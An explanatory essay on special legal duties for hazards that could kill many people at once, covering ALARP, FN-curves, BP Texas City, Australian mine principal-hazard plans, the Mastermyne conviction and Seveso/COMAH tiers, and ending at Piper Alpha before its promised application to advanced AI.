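# Special legal duties for hazards that could kill many people at once, and their use for advanced AI

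## Why safety law treats hazards that can kill several people at once differently

General safety law requires employers to look for what could hurt people, judge how serious the danger is, and take precautions to match. Some laws add heavier duties for multi-fatality hazards, which are sources of harm that could kill several people in one event. Examples include a fire in a coal mine, a toxic release from a chemical plant, the collapse of a dam, and the failure of an airliner's controls. The extra duties apply even when the event is very unlikely. Legislators have begun to take the same approach to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). California's law, for example, sets its threshold at harm to more than 50 people in a single incident.

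### Hazard, risk and the ordinary duty

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", although the words mean much the same thing in everyday speech. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator makes decisions, defines a hazard as the potential for harm that comes from something's own properties. A risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a specified way. A store of flammable liquid is always a hazard, but the risk from it depends on how much liquid there is, how it is contained and who works nearby.

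Risk combines the likelihood of a harm over some period, usually a year, with its severity. A fall from a ladder is fairly likely and hurts one person, whereas an explosion in a tank farm is very unlikely but could kill dozens. Multiplying the yearly likelihood by the number of deaths gives expected deaths, the average number per year over a very long run.

HSE asks employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. Some events, such as HSE's example of an earthquake, are foreseeable but improbable, and whether an employer has to consider one depends on how severely it would harm people. Severity therefore matters in the general law, even for hazards outside any special category.

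British employers owe most of their safety duties "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case on the phrase is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Mr Edwards died when a section of underground roadway collapsed on him, and his widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner in breach could escape civil liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note by the English advice charity CASCAIDr. The Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*.

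Lord Justice Asquith described the proof as a computation. The owner puts the amount of risk on one side of the scales and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The defence succeeds only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. In symbols, a duty holder (the person or company that the law makes responsible) must adopt a measure unless

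C > k × ΔR

where C is the sacrifice, ΔR is the value of the risk removed, and k is some number larger than one. A measure that costs a little more than it is worth is still compulsory. No value for k comes out of the case, and HSE remarks that there is little guidance from the courts on the test. Risk specialists usually write "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

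### Why rare disasters escape it

This duty formally covers the tank explosion as fully as the ladder, but ΔR is harder to estimate for the explosion. A large employer can estimate the risk of falls from its own accident book. The book has no entries for a disaster that would happen once in several thousand years, and it very probably never will, whether managers run the plant well or badly.

Suppose that a well-run plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a disaster each year and a neglected plant has a 1 in 500 chance. The well-run plant has a 99.4% chance of getting through thirty years without a disaster, and the neglected one has a 94.2% chance. After thirty years without a disaster at either plant, an inspector who looked only at their records could hardly tell them apart.

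An estimate of expected deaths can mislead even when it is correct. A measure that halves a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of killing 50 people saves 0.005 expected deaths a year, or an average of one death every 200 years. A manager who compares the price of a new relief system with that figure may honestly conclude that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Firms without a record of disasters tend to rely on counts of minor injuries, because those are the figures they have. BP did so at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 contractors and injured another 180 people. According to the March 2007 final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), operators restarting a processing unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. Sixteen minutes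 before the explosion, the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves then opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. A vapour cloud spread across the ground until it ignited, most probably from an idling pickup truck. The contractors who died were in and around temporary trailers, some of which stood only 121 feet from the base of the stack.

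Twenty-three workers had died at the refinery in the previous thirty years, but its injury rate was very low. In July 2004 site managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP chief executive. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that the year's safety performance might be the best ever. Over the same period, measures related to explosion risk were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and by the end of 2004 staff had completed only a third of the actions arising from investigations of process incidents. A BP vice-president said that executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving.

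At the CSB's urging, BP commissioned an outside review of its five US refineries, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns releases of dangerous material or energy, which can kill many. The panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The two kinds of accident have different causes, so handrails and seat belts do not prevent accidents caused by a corroded pipe or a false level reading. The panel added that a long stretch without a process accident can lead to complacency.

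One refinery cannot show how weakly injury rates and disasters are related in general, but BP's mistake was common. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) records that companies at the time typically relied on personal injury figures, and that the industry adopted a standard for process safety indicators only in 2010. In its 2007 report, the CSB also criticised the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes.

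### Societal risk and the frequency-number curve

If experience cannot reveal the danger, someone has to estimate it. The usual measure is individual risk, the chance that a particular person will die from the activity in a year. HSE's upper limits are 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. A plant with 1,000 people living around it might have a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 of them. If all are equally exposed, each resident's risk is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the public limit. The plant would meet that limit even though one explosion could kill 50 people, so regulators also look at societal risk, the risk of many deaths in one event, whoever the victims are.

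The standard way to show societal risk is a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) describes how to construct one. An analyst lists the possible accidents, estimates a frequency and a death toll for each, and then, for every number N, adds up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill N or more people. The table shows this calculation for an invented plant.

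| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of at least this many deaths | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small fire | 1 | 0.008 | 0.0089 | 0.008 |
| Large fire | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.008 |
| Explosion | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The curve plots the fourth column against the second on logarithmic scales. A regulator can draw a limit line on the chart and check whether the curve stays below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, describes such a line by its starting point, its slope and any cut-off. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. With a steeper slope, it has to be rarer still, so the line builds in an aversion to multiple deaths, as Risktec's consultancy note *Societal risk criteria* observes.

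HSE's own criterion is a single point on this chart. *Reducing risks, protecting people* proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Under HSE's scheme, an activity with an intolerable risk is ruled out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons for keeping the activity. For a tolerable risk, the duty holder weighs cost against safety as *Edwards* laid down.

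HSE is plainly weighing something besides expected deaths when it applies this limit. For an accident that kills exactly 50 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 means 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one death a century. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564, so about 146 workers at that average rate also produced 0.01 expected deaths a year, and HSE regarded such rates as well inside its limits. Miners are paid for the work and neighbours are not, but the difference in treatment remains when only neighbours are compared. If a thousand residents each faced a risk just under 1 in 10,000 a year, from accidents that killed one person at a time, they would suffer nearly 0.1 expected deaths a year without crossing either of HSE's numerical limits. That is nearly ten times the expected deaths at which HSE calls the 50-death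 accident intolerable.

The figure came from a political judgment. From around 1980, British officials studied the risk to people living near a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that decision. It calls the number a guideline, applies it directly only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not suit the risk of a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

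It also has limited practical force. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which covers chemical sites, quotes guidance that judgments of gross disproportion should reflect the prospect of many people dying at once. Yet HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions where the risk is purely societal, and of looking to operators to take affordable measures voluntarily.

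### Whether fifty deaths together count for more

One argument for giving extra weight to accidents that kill several people at once is that they can damage public trust. HSE notes that people may find an activity unacceptable after an accident such as a railway disaster, even though the average risk to each of them was low. It shows how far this can go with a 1993 canoeing accident at Lyme Bay, in which four young people died. The past risk of death in such activities was low, and regulators normally reserved licensing for activities that could endanger large numbers of people if badly managed. But public consultation supported licensing, and the rules came into force in 1996.

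Another reason is irreversibility. An employer can learn from early deaths and prevent some of the later ones when deaths come one at a time, but not when fifty people die in one explosion. Uncertainty is also a reason, because a frequency of 1 in 5,000 is estimated with a model, and if the model is wrong by a factor of ten, nobody is likely to find out in time. HSE's procedures follow the precautionary principle here, which holds that a lack of certainty is no reason for failing to act.

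The opposing view is that each death should count the same. A worker killed in an explosion with 49 others loses no more than one who dies alone in a fall from a roof. If the same money could prevent either one expected death from explosions or three from falls, a regulator who spends it on explosions accepts two extra expected deaths. Economists use the term "catastrophe aversion" for a preference for many small accidents over one large one when the expected number of deaths is the same. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) test whether several methods of valuing lives have this property.

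*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that the limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. For example, a line of slope −1 through HSE's point allows 10 deaths once in 1,000 years and 50 deaths once in 5,000. The invented plant in the table stays below this line everywhere, with 0.021 expected deaths a year. A second plant, whose only possible accident is an explosion that kills 50 people once in 4,000 years, breaches the line with 0.0125 expected deaths a year, so the test rejects the plant that would kill fewer people on average. Evans and Verlander propose that regulators instead minimise expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. Regulators could still give large accidents extra weight, but they would have to state that weight openly.

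Much of the case for giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people holds even if every death counts equally. Public fear and lost confidence are further harms to add to the deaths, and an unreliable risk model is a reason to raise the estimate. The claim that fifty deaths are worse simply because they happen together is the hardest part to defend, but special duties do not depend on it. A legislator who counts all deaths equally still has good reason to make firms search for disasters that will never appear in their own records. Forbidding an activity at 0.01 expected deaths a year requires a stronger argument, and HSE's argument rests largely on what ministers accepted at Canvey Island.

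### What such a law has to settle

A law that creates a special category of hazard must set a severity threshold, the amount of harm at which the extra duties begin. HSE's guideline uses 50 deaths, but nothing in the reasoning above justifies choosing that number over 5 or 500. The drafters must also decide whether all the deaths have to come from one event and how likely the harm must be. They can state the likelihood as a frequency, as HSE does, or use words such as "foreseeable" and leave people to argue about what they mean.

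Someone must also designate hazards, which means deciding whether a particular mine, plant or product belongs in the category. If the operator decides, the choice rests with the party that knows the hazard best and has the most to lose by admitting it. The law must then set out what designation requires, such as an inspection, a written plan or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is safe enough). It must also specify who, if anyone, can stop the activity, and whether that person can act on an estimate of the risk or must wait for an accident.

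## Principal hazards in Australian and New Zealand mines

Mining law in Australia and New Zealand sets its severity threshold at two deaths, far below the fifty in HSE's guideline. The law usually calls a hazard that could kill two or more people a "principal hazard", and the mine operator must write a separate management plan for each one. The rules mainly protect workers inside the mine, not people who live nearby.

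### Moura, Gretley and Pike River

Three coal mining disasters did much to create the legal category of principal hazards. On 7 August 1994 an explosion at the Moura No. 2 mine in Queensland killed eleven miners. Coal in a newly sealed part of the mine had probably heated up on its own and ignited methane. In 1999 Queensland passed the Coal Mining Safety and Health Act, which requires mines to identify principal hazards and plan for them.

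In November 1996, miners at the Gretley colliery in New South Wales cut into the flooded workings of an abandoned mine, and the water drowned four of them. Their maps showed the old workings more than 100 metres away. A state industrial court convicted coal companies and individuals of safety breaches in several prosecutions, including the one that followed the Gretley deaths, *McMartin v Newcastle Wallsend Coal Company*. The convictions were appealed to the New South Wales Court of Appeal, according to the case note *Coal Industry Safety Breach Appeals Challenge OHS Laws*.

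On 19 November 2010 methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine on New Zealand's South Island, killing 29 men. A Royal Commission found in 2012 that methane had been reported at explosive levels 21 times in the 48 days before the explosion. It also found that the safety statistics given to the company's board were mainly injury rates and time lost to accidents. BP had taken reassurance from similar figures at Texas City. New Zealand added principal hazard plans to its mining regulations in 2013.

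Self-heating coal, old flooded workings and methane had killed miners for generations. Legislators could therefore list the main hazards and concentrate on making operators manage them.

### What the definitions cover

Each Australian state makes its own safety law, but most have adopted national model regulations, sometimes with changes. Regulation 612 of the model defines a principal hazard broadly, as any activity, substance, structure or other circumstance of mining that meets a test of severity and likelihood. AustLII's *Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites) Regulation 2014* (2014) gives the version that New South Wales enacted, which the state has since remade. Queensland's coal law and the laws of Victoria and New Zealand have their own wording.

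| Law | Severity threshold | Likelihood test | Events that count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model regulation 612 (followed in New South Wales and Western Australia) | "multiple deaths" | "reasonable potential" | one incident, or a series of recurring incidents |
| Queensland's coal mining Act | "multiple fatalities" | "potential" | not specified |
| Victoria's regulations, under the name "major mining hazard" | "more than one fatality" | "potential" to cause an incident that kills, or poses a significant risk of killing | one incident |
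| New Zealand's mining regulations | "multiple fatalities" | "could create a risk" | one accident, or a series of recurring accidents |

The severity threshold is the same everywhere, since "multiple" means two or more deaths. The definitions differ on whether the deaths must come from one event. The model regulation and New Zealand's also count deaths from a series of recurring incidents. The standard example is heavy and light vehicles sharing mine roads. One collision might kill only one person, but if the same work goes on every day, a later collision could kill another.

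The category of principal hazards extends well beyond those that could kill many people at once. The New South Wales list includes airborne dust, which harms workers slowly, and regulators suggest that operators also consider falls from height and confined spaces. Western Australia's suggestions include lone and isolated work, which would rarely kill more than one person at a time. A category this broad covers much of what kills miners, but it also puts ordinary accidents in the same class as explosions. The likelihood test is then the main way to keep the number of plans manageable.

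### Low likelihood and "reasonable potential"

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Preparing a principal hazard management plan* (2022) explains that legislation singles out these hazards because their consequences could be very serious, even when an incident is unlikely. But it also tells operators that a risk that is "theoretically possible, but extremely unlikely to occur" does not have a reasonable potential to occur, so it falls outside the category.

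WorkSafe Western Australia's *Principal mining hazard management plans* (2025) repeats the exclusion almost word for word. Both regulators use earthquakes as an example. Natural seismic activity occurs in Australia, but it would not usually be a principal hazard unless the mine is in a zone where it has a significant effect. A mine whose own digging can set off dangerous tremors may have to treat them as a principal hazard. The Western Australian guide also lists earthquakes among further hazards that may qualify, so much depends on the operator's judgment about its own site.

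The two passages are compatible if "low" and "extremely unlikely" refer to different ranges of probability, but neither regulator gives a number for the boundary. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening at a given mine each year. A manager who runs the mine for ten years has a 0.2% chance of seeing it, and could honestly call it extremely unlikely. In a country with 100 such mines, the chance of at least one accident in fifty years is 63%. If every manager leaves the hazard out, the industry will probably have a disaster that no mine planned for.

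Another problem is that the operator decides whether a hazard belongs in the category before making the full assessment that would show how likely an accident is. An operator who believed Gretley's maps, which were wrong, would have thought an inrush from the old workings extremely unlikely. Queensland's "potential" and New Zealand's "could create a risk" deal with this better, at least if read literally, because a flooded mine nearby has the potential to drown people whatever the map shows.

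The argument for excluding remote hazards is that almost any hazard would otherwise qualify. An operator with forty plans, most of them for events that no one expects, may give less attention to the five that matter. One compromise would be to exclude a hazard only after someone has checked the evidence for thinking it remote, for example by drilling ahead to test for old workings. The New South Wales guide comes close to this by suggesting that anyone choosing an assessment method ask whether it challenges the assumption that the operator needs no new knowledge about the hazard. But that advice applies only to hazards already in the category.

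### Who puts a hazard in the category

Designation is partly a matter of law and partly up to the operator. The New South Wales regulations name nine hazards for mines. In the 2014 text these were:

- ground failure
- inrush of water or another substance
- shafts and winding systems
- gas outbursts
- spontaneous combustion
- subsidence
- roads and vehicle areas
- air quality and dust
- fire or explosion

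In the 2014 text, the words "reasonable potential" also apply to the named hazards, so being on the list is not enough to make something a principal hazard. But because the list names inrush, an operator whose mine is next to a flooded one cannot plausibly claim never to have considered it.

Operators must identify anything else at their mine that meets the definition. In New South Wales, they must give workers a role in identifying principal hazards and consult them on the risk assessment. Workers may well know more about a hazard, such as a cracked roof they work under, than the person writing the plan. At a coal mine, the operator must also consult the safety and health representatives for the site and for the industry.

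Recommended sources for identifying hazards include incident investigations, inspections, safety audits and a mine's historical records. If the mine has never had an explosion, its operator depends more on the statutory list and what has happened elsewhere.

### A roof fall, from assessment to plan

A roof fall shows how the duties work in practice. Suppose that an operator wants to drive a new roadway through weak rock in an underground coal mine. It has identified ground failure as a principal hazard, and the event it wants to prevent is a fall of rock onto the crew. (The details that follow are invented, but the steps are those in the New South Wales and Western Australian guides.)

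A person or group competent to judge the hazard first assesses it, both alone and in combination with other hazards. For example, water could soften the rock, and a rock fall could block the flow of air and let methane build up, so the assessment has to cover gas as well as rock.

The group might then draw a bow-tie diagram, a method that WorkSafe Western Australia describes in detail. The roof fall goes in the middle. The left side shows the events that could lead to it, such as an unmapped fault in the rock, a roadway cut too wide, or supports put in late. The right side shows the possible outcomes: the fall crushes some of the crew, traps others, or cuts off their air.

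The group then adds controls, or safety measures, between the stages. Preventative controls go on the left, between the causes and the fall. They might include drilling ahead to find faults, a maximum roadway width, engineer-designed steel supports, and instruments that measure roof movement. Mitigating controls go on the right and reduce the harm after the rock falls. The operator could limit how many people work at the face, fit a strong canopy to the machine, and keep rescue equipment and a second exit ready. The diagram is useful largely because it makes a line with few controls easy to see.

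After drawing the bow-tie diagram, the group estimates how severe and how likely the event is with existing controls in place, and considers how well each control works. The diagram does not provide these estimates, and it shows only the causes that someone thought to include.

The operator chooses among possible controls by using the hierarchy of controls, a ranking from the most reliable kind to the least:

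1. Eliminate the hazard, perhaps by sending the roadway through stronger rock.
2. Substitute something safer, isolate people from the hazard, or use an engineering control. A remotely operated machine could install the supports, or steel frames could hold up the roof.
3. Use administrative controls, such as a rule against walking beyond the last support, and protective equipment such as helmets.

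The operator should use third-level measures only for the risk that remains after the first two levels. A helmet does little against several tonnes of rock, and a rule protects only people who follow it. Higher-ranked measures can also create new dangers. For example, the NSW Resources Regulator warns that remotely controlled machinery has caused deaths in mining.

All of these duties apply so far as is reasonably practicable, and the regulator accepts that eliminating a hazard may not be practicable if it would prevent the task from going ahead. If an operator can remove the danger only by not digging the roadway, it may therefore still be allowed to dig, provided that it minimises the remaining risk.

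A critical control is one whose absence or failure would significantly increase the risk even if the other controls remained in place. Western Australia's guide suggests looking for a control that protects against several hazards, prevents the most likely cause, or limits very severe consequences. A control may also be critical if its backups are weak or there are few barriers. Here the roof supports are an obvious candidate, because without them the crew would depend on the strength of the rock.

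For each critical control, the operator defines what the control must achieve, how to check it and what would trigger immediate action. For roof supports, the operator might specify their spacing and strength, have a supervisor inspect them every shift, and stop work if one is missing. An inspector would have very little to test if the instruction were only to "maintain adequate roof support".

The management plan describes the hazard, the assessment, the controls, and the training and supervision that workers will receive. In Western Australia it must also explain why the operator adopted or rejected each control it considered. An investigator can then see whether the operator rejected a safer method, and why.

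### Stopping work, audit and review

In New South Wales, an operator must not carry out work that gives rise to a principal hazard until it has prepared the management plan for that hazard. This ban applies automatically, without anyone having to show that an accident is likely. But the operator writes the plan, so it can also end the ban by finishing it.

Once work has begun, a trigger action response plan sets out what workers should do as conditions get worse. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Principal mining hazard management plan* (2025) gives an example with four levels. The first level is for normal conditions, the second calls for closer observation, the third for restricted access or changes to the work, and the fourth for immediate evacuation. In the invented roadway, the operator might move to the second level when the roof has sagged by 5 millimetres and to the fourth at 20. Because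 these thresholds would be set in advance, a supervisor would not have to argue during a night shift about whether 20 millimetres was serious.

Government inspectors have a separate power under the general work health and safety Acts of both states to prohibit an activity that involves a serious risk from immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard. Workers can also refuse to carry on with such work. It is hard to show that a rare disaster is imminent. A visibly moving roof fits the description, but it is much less clear that a mine with inadequate gas monitoring does if there has been no gas alarm that day.

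Competent people should audit the plan regularly, and the guides recommend both internal and external audits. The operator must review the plan at least every three years and after certain events, including a change to the workplace or the way people work, evidence that a control is failing, and any incident the operator must report to the regulator. In New South Wales, a health and safety representative can also request a review.

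### Evidence that the plans work

The number of deaths is a poor test of whether these rules work, even across a whole industry. Suppose a country averages one mining disaster every ten years, and a new law halves the rate. The chance of fifteen years without a disaster rises from 22% to 47%. Whether a disaster happened in those fifteen years would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the law had worked.

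In the thirty years after Moura, no accident at an Australian coal mine killed as many people. Better plans may be part of the reason, but the machinery and the number of people underground also changed. Luck also played a part. In May 2020 an explosion at the Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland severely burned five miners, all of whom survived.

In October 2025 an explosion at the Endeavor mine in Cobar, New South Wales, killed Patrick McMullen and Holly Clarke. Fire and explosion had been on the state's list of principal hazards for more than a decade. A year later the workers' families were still waiting for an explanation, according to *Australia* (2026), an article on the strongly anti-corporate World Socialist Web Site. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether the operator missed the hazard, chose poor controls or failed to maintain good ones.

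Audits can find a missing control before anyone dies, so in principle they are better evidence than death counts. Their value depends on whether the auditor checks conditions underground or only the paperwork. Under the guides, operators should show audit records to worker representatives, but this does little to help outsiders compare mines.

Court cases show that companies can have safety systems and not follow them. Mondaq's *Industrial manslaughter and gross negligence cases* describes the conviction of Young Mining Company in New South Wales in April 2026, after a worker slipped into an unguarded chute and suffered severe crush and spinal injuries. The court found that the company had ignored its own safety systems and put production first. In a 2026 case about the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, the New Zealand High Court held that systems that "look good on paper" are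 not enough, and that company officers must understand how people actually do the work. New Zealand's Parliament was considering a bill in the same period that would define "critical risk" and require firms to prioritise it.

### The Mastermyne conviction

The best-known recent prosecution concerns a tunnel roof that collapsed at the Crinum coal mine in Queensland on 14 September 2021. It fell on two men who were installing supports, killing Graham Dawson, 62, and seriously injuring a younger colleague. Mastermyne Crinum Operations, a subsidiary of the mining contractor Mastermyne Group, operated the mine.

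The operator had changed how it held up the roof. An expert had recommended a method that used steel frames, according to court documents described in another World Socialist Web Site article. The documents alleged that the company instead used sprayed concrete without the frames, and had not identified the risks of abandoning the original method. At sentencing, the judge spoke of "clear warning signs" and an "alarming" lack of consultation about the change.

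In March 2026 a jury found Mastermyne guilty of industrial manslaughter by a majority verdict. Creamer Media's *Mastermyne found guilty of industrial manslaughter over 2021 fatality* reports that the case followed an investigation by the state mining regulator. The Mining and Energy Union's *Justice served* (2026) says the union had also recommended a prosecution. On 1 May the District Court in Brisbane fined the company A$7 million and ordered it to pay A$299,000 in costs. The judge called the conduct "a gross breach of safety obligations".

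This was the first industrial manslaughter conviction under Queensland's coal mining Act, though not the first in the state. A court fined Brisbane Auto Recycling A$3 million in 2020, the previous record for the offence, according to HR Legal's *Queensland Records First Industrial Manslaughter Conviction* (2026). Mastermyne's fine was roughly half the maximum under the mining law, which is about A$13.8 million.

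The Mining and Energy Union's *Justice served by historic industrial manslaughter penalty* (2026) called the fine a watershed, while the World Socialist Web Site called it small. Mastermyne Group reported an underlying profit of A$4.1 million for the second half of 2025, and at that rate the fine equals about ten months' profit. After the verdict, the company said that insurance might reduce any financial liability from the case. If the insurance covers fines, it removes much of their deterrent effect.

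The conviction is better evidence about enforcement than about the principal hazard category, because industrial manslaughter requires one death and criminal negligence, whether or not the hazard could have killed several people. Roof falls are a well-known danger in coal mining, and an expert had already recommended a way to support the roof at Crinum. The weak point was a change to a control that lives depended on, and a change like that should prompt a fresh assessment.

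The case also shows that punishment can be slow. The verdict came four and a half years after the collapse, and the company has appealed. As of late May 2026, the courts had yet to decide separate safety charges against two of its managers.

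## Chemical plants and offshore platforms

Under mining law, the operator judges whether a hazard has a reasonable potential to kill several people. European law on chemical sites requires much less judgment because it lists dangerous substances with a quantity for each. The operator of a site that holds the listed quantity has the special duties, however unlikely an accident is. British law requires operators of offshore oil and gas platforms to persuade the regulator that a platform is safe before they run it.

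### Seveso and the list of substances

On 10 July 1976 a chemical reaction overheated at the ICMESA factory in Brianza, north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin over Seveso and neighbouring towns. Animals died and many children developed a severe skin disease, but the cloud killed nobody outright. The accident alarmed the European public, and in 1982 the European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive (Eunews, 2026). The present version, Seveso III, is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). Great Britain implemented most of it through *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), known as COMAH, and kept the regulations after leaving the EU.

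Under COMAH, a major accident is an event, such as a major emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments at a covered site, involves a dangerous substance, and leads to serious danger to human health or the environment. The danger can be immediate or delayed, and inside or outside the site. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. A law that counted only immediate deaths would not have covered the accident at Seveso, which caused none.

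In practice, the list of substances does the work of a severity threshold. Each entry has two quantities. A site that reaches the first belongs to the lower tier, and one that reaches the second belongs to the upper tier, which has heavier duties. These are some of the quantities in the European Union's list:

| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phosgene, a poison gas used in making plastics | 0.3 | 0.75 |
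| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) | 50 | 200 |
| Ammonium nitrate, fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Petrol, diesel and other petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |

For the most toxic dioxins the upper-tier quantity is one kilogram. Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people an accident could hurt, since it ignores how far away the nearest houses are. But an inspector can check it against tank sizes and delivery records. (The US state laws on AI use the computing power spent on training a model in a similar way.)

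This kind of designation does not depend on how likely an accident is. A well-run plant and a neglected one with the same tanks fall in the same tier, and neither operator can avoid it by arguing that an explosion is extremely unlikely. Probability matters only because the operator must count any listed substance that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control, as well as those it means to keep. The dioxin at ICMESA, for example, formed in quantity when the reaction overheated, though the company did not make it as a product.

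COMAH excludes some activities altogether, including military sites, most mining, transport by road and rail, and offshore oil and gas.

### Adding up several substances

A site could hold a little less than the listed quantity of several substances and be as dangerous as one that holds a lot of a single substance. The directive therefore has an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its listed quantity, Q, and adds up the results. The site is in the tier if

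q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Suppose a site holds 3 tonnes of hydrogen and 25 tonnes of LPG. Neither reaches its lower-tier quantity. The sum using the lower-tier quantities is 3/5 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the site is covered. The sum using the upper-tier quantities is 3/50 + 25/200 = 0.06 + 0.125 = 0.185, so the site stays in the lower tier.

The operator does this calculation separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the law applies if any of the three totals reaches 1. Hydrogen and LPG both count as physical hazards because they burn. If the site held 0.2 tonnes of phosgene instead of the LPG, the fractions would be 0.6 for hydrogen and 0.67 for phosgene. These add up to more than 1, but phosgene is a health hazard and hydrogen is not, so the operator does not add them and the site falls outside the law. This is a weakness, because a hydrogen explosion could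 burst the phosgene tank.

An operator counts the largest quantities likely to be on site at any one time, even if a tank is half empty on the day of an inspection. The operator can leave a substance out of the sum if the amount is 2% or less of the listed quantity (100 kilograms of hydrogen, for the lower tier) and is stored where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

### What each tier must do

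Every operator must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, a guide for operators, interprets this as reducing risks to people as low as is reasonably practicable. The comparison of cost and risk from *Edwards* therefore applies here too. Under COMAH, the operator must also demonstrate to the regulator that it has taken these measures, so a record without accidents is not enough.

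| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the regulator of the site, its substances and its surroundings | Yes | Yes |
| Write a major accident prevention policy and run a safety management system | Yes | Yes |
| Write a safety report | No | Yes, with a review at least every five years |
| Write an emergency plan for the site | Only as part of the management system | Yes, with a test at least every three years |
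| Send safety information to neighbours | No | Yes, at least every five years |

The prevention policy is usually a short document that sets out aims and responsibilities. The much longer safety report describes the site, its processes and its surroundings, then sets out the possible major accidents, what could trigger each one, and how probable each is or the conditions in which it might happen. The operator must then show that its equipment and procedures are adequate for those accidents. The likelihood of an accident affects which precautions the operator must take, but not whether the site is covered.

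Emergency plans at upper-tier sites must cover rare events as well. HSE's examples are a vessel failing catastrophically and several tanks catching fire after an explosion. The local authority uses information from the operator to write a second plan for the area around the site, and must test it at least every three years. The regulator can exempt the authority if it concludes that an accident at the site could not endanger anyone outside, but it must give written reasons.

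The regulator publishes basic information about every covered site online, including the date of the last routine inspection visit, so neighbours can find out what they live next to without having to ask. The operator of an upper-tier site must also send people in the danger area instructions on what to do in an accident.

COMAH also deals with hazards that no single operator would see. The regulator must identify groups of sites where an accident at one could set off or worsen an accident at another. Operators in each group must exchange information and account for each other's hazards in their own policies and plans.

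### Who can stop a plant

The operator of a new upper-tier site must send the regulator a safety report before building the site and again before starting it up, although it need not repeat information that is still valid. It cannot begin either stage until it has received the regulator's conclusions. In England, HSE and the Environment Agency act together as the regulator.

The regulator must prohibit all or part of a plant from operating if the measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient", though it commits no offence if it fails to act. It may also prohibit operation if the operator has missed a deadline for a report. This power is stronger than the one Australian mine inspectors have under the general safety Acts, because the regulator does not have to show that an accident is imminent. The operator can appeal to an employment tribunal. An individual who breaks the regulations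 can go to prison for up to two years.

Authorities in the EU do use the equivalent power. Between 2019 and 2022, nine of the 27 member states closed all or part of 67 sites, 0.6% of those covered, because of serious deficiencies, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). The other eighteen may have had no plant that bad, or their inspectors may have been slower to find one or less willing to close it.

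### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 167 men. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator should have to present a safety case to the regulator. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992.

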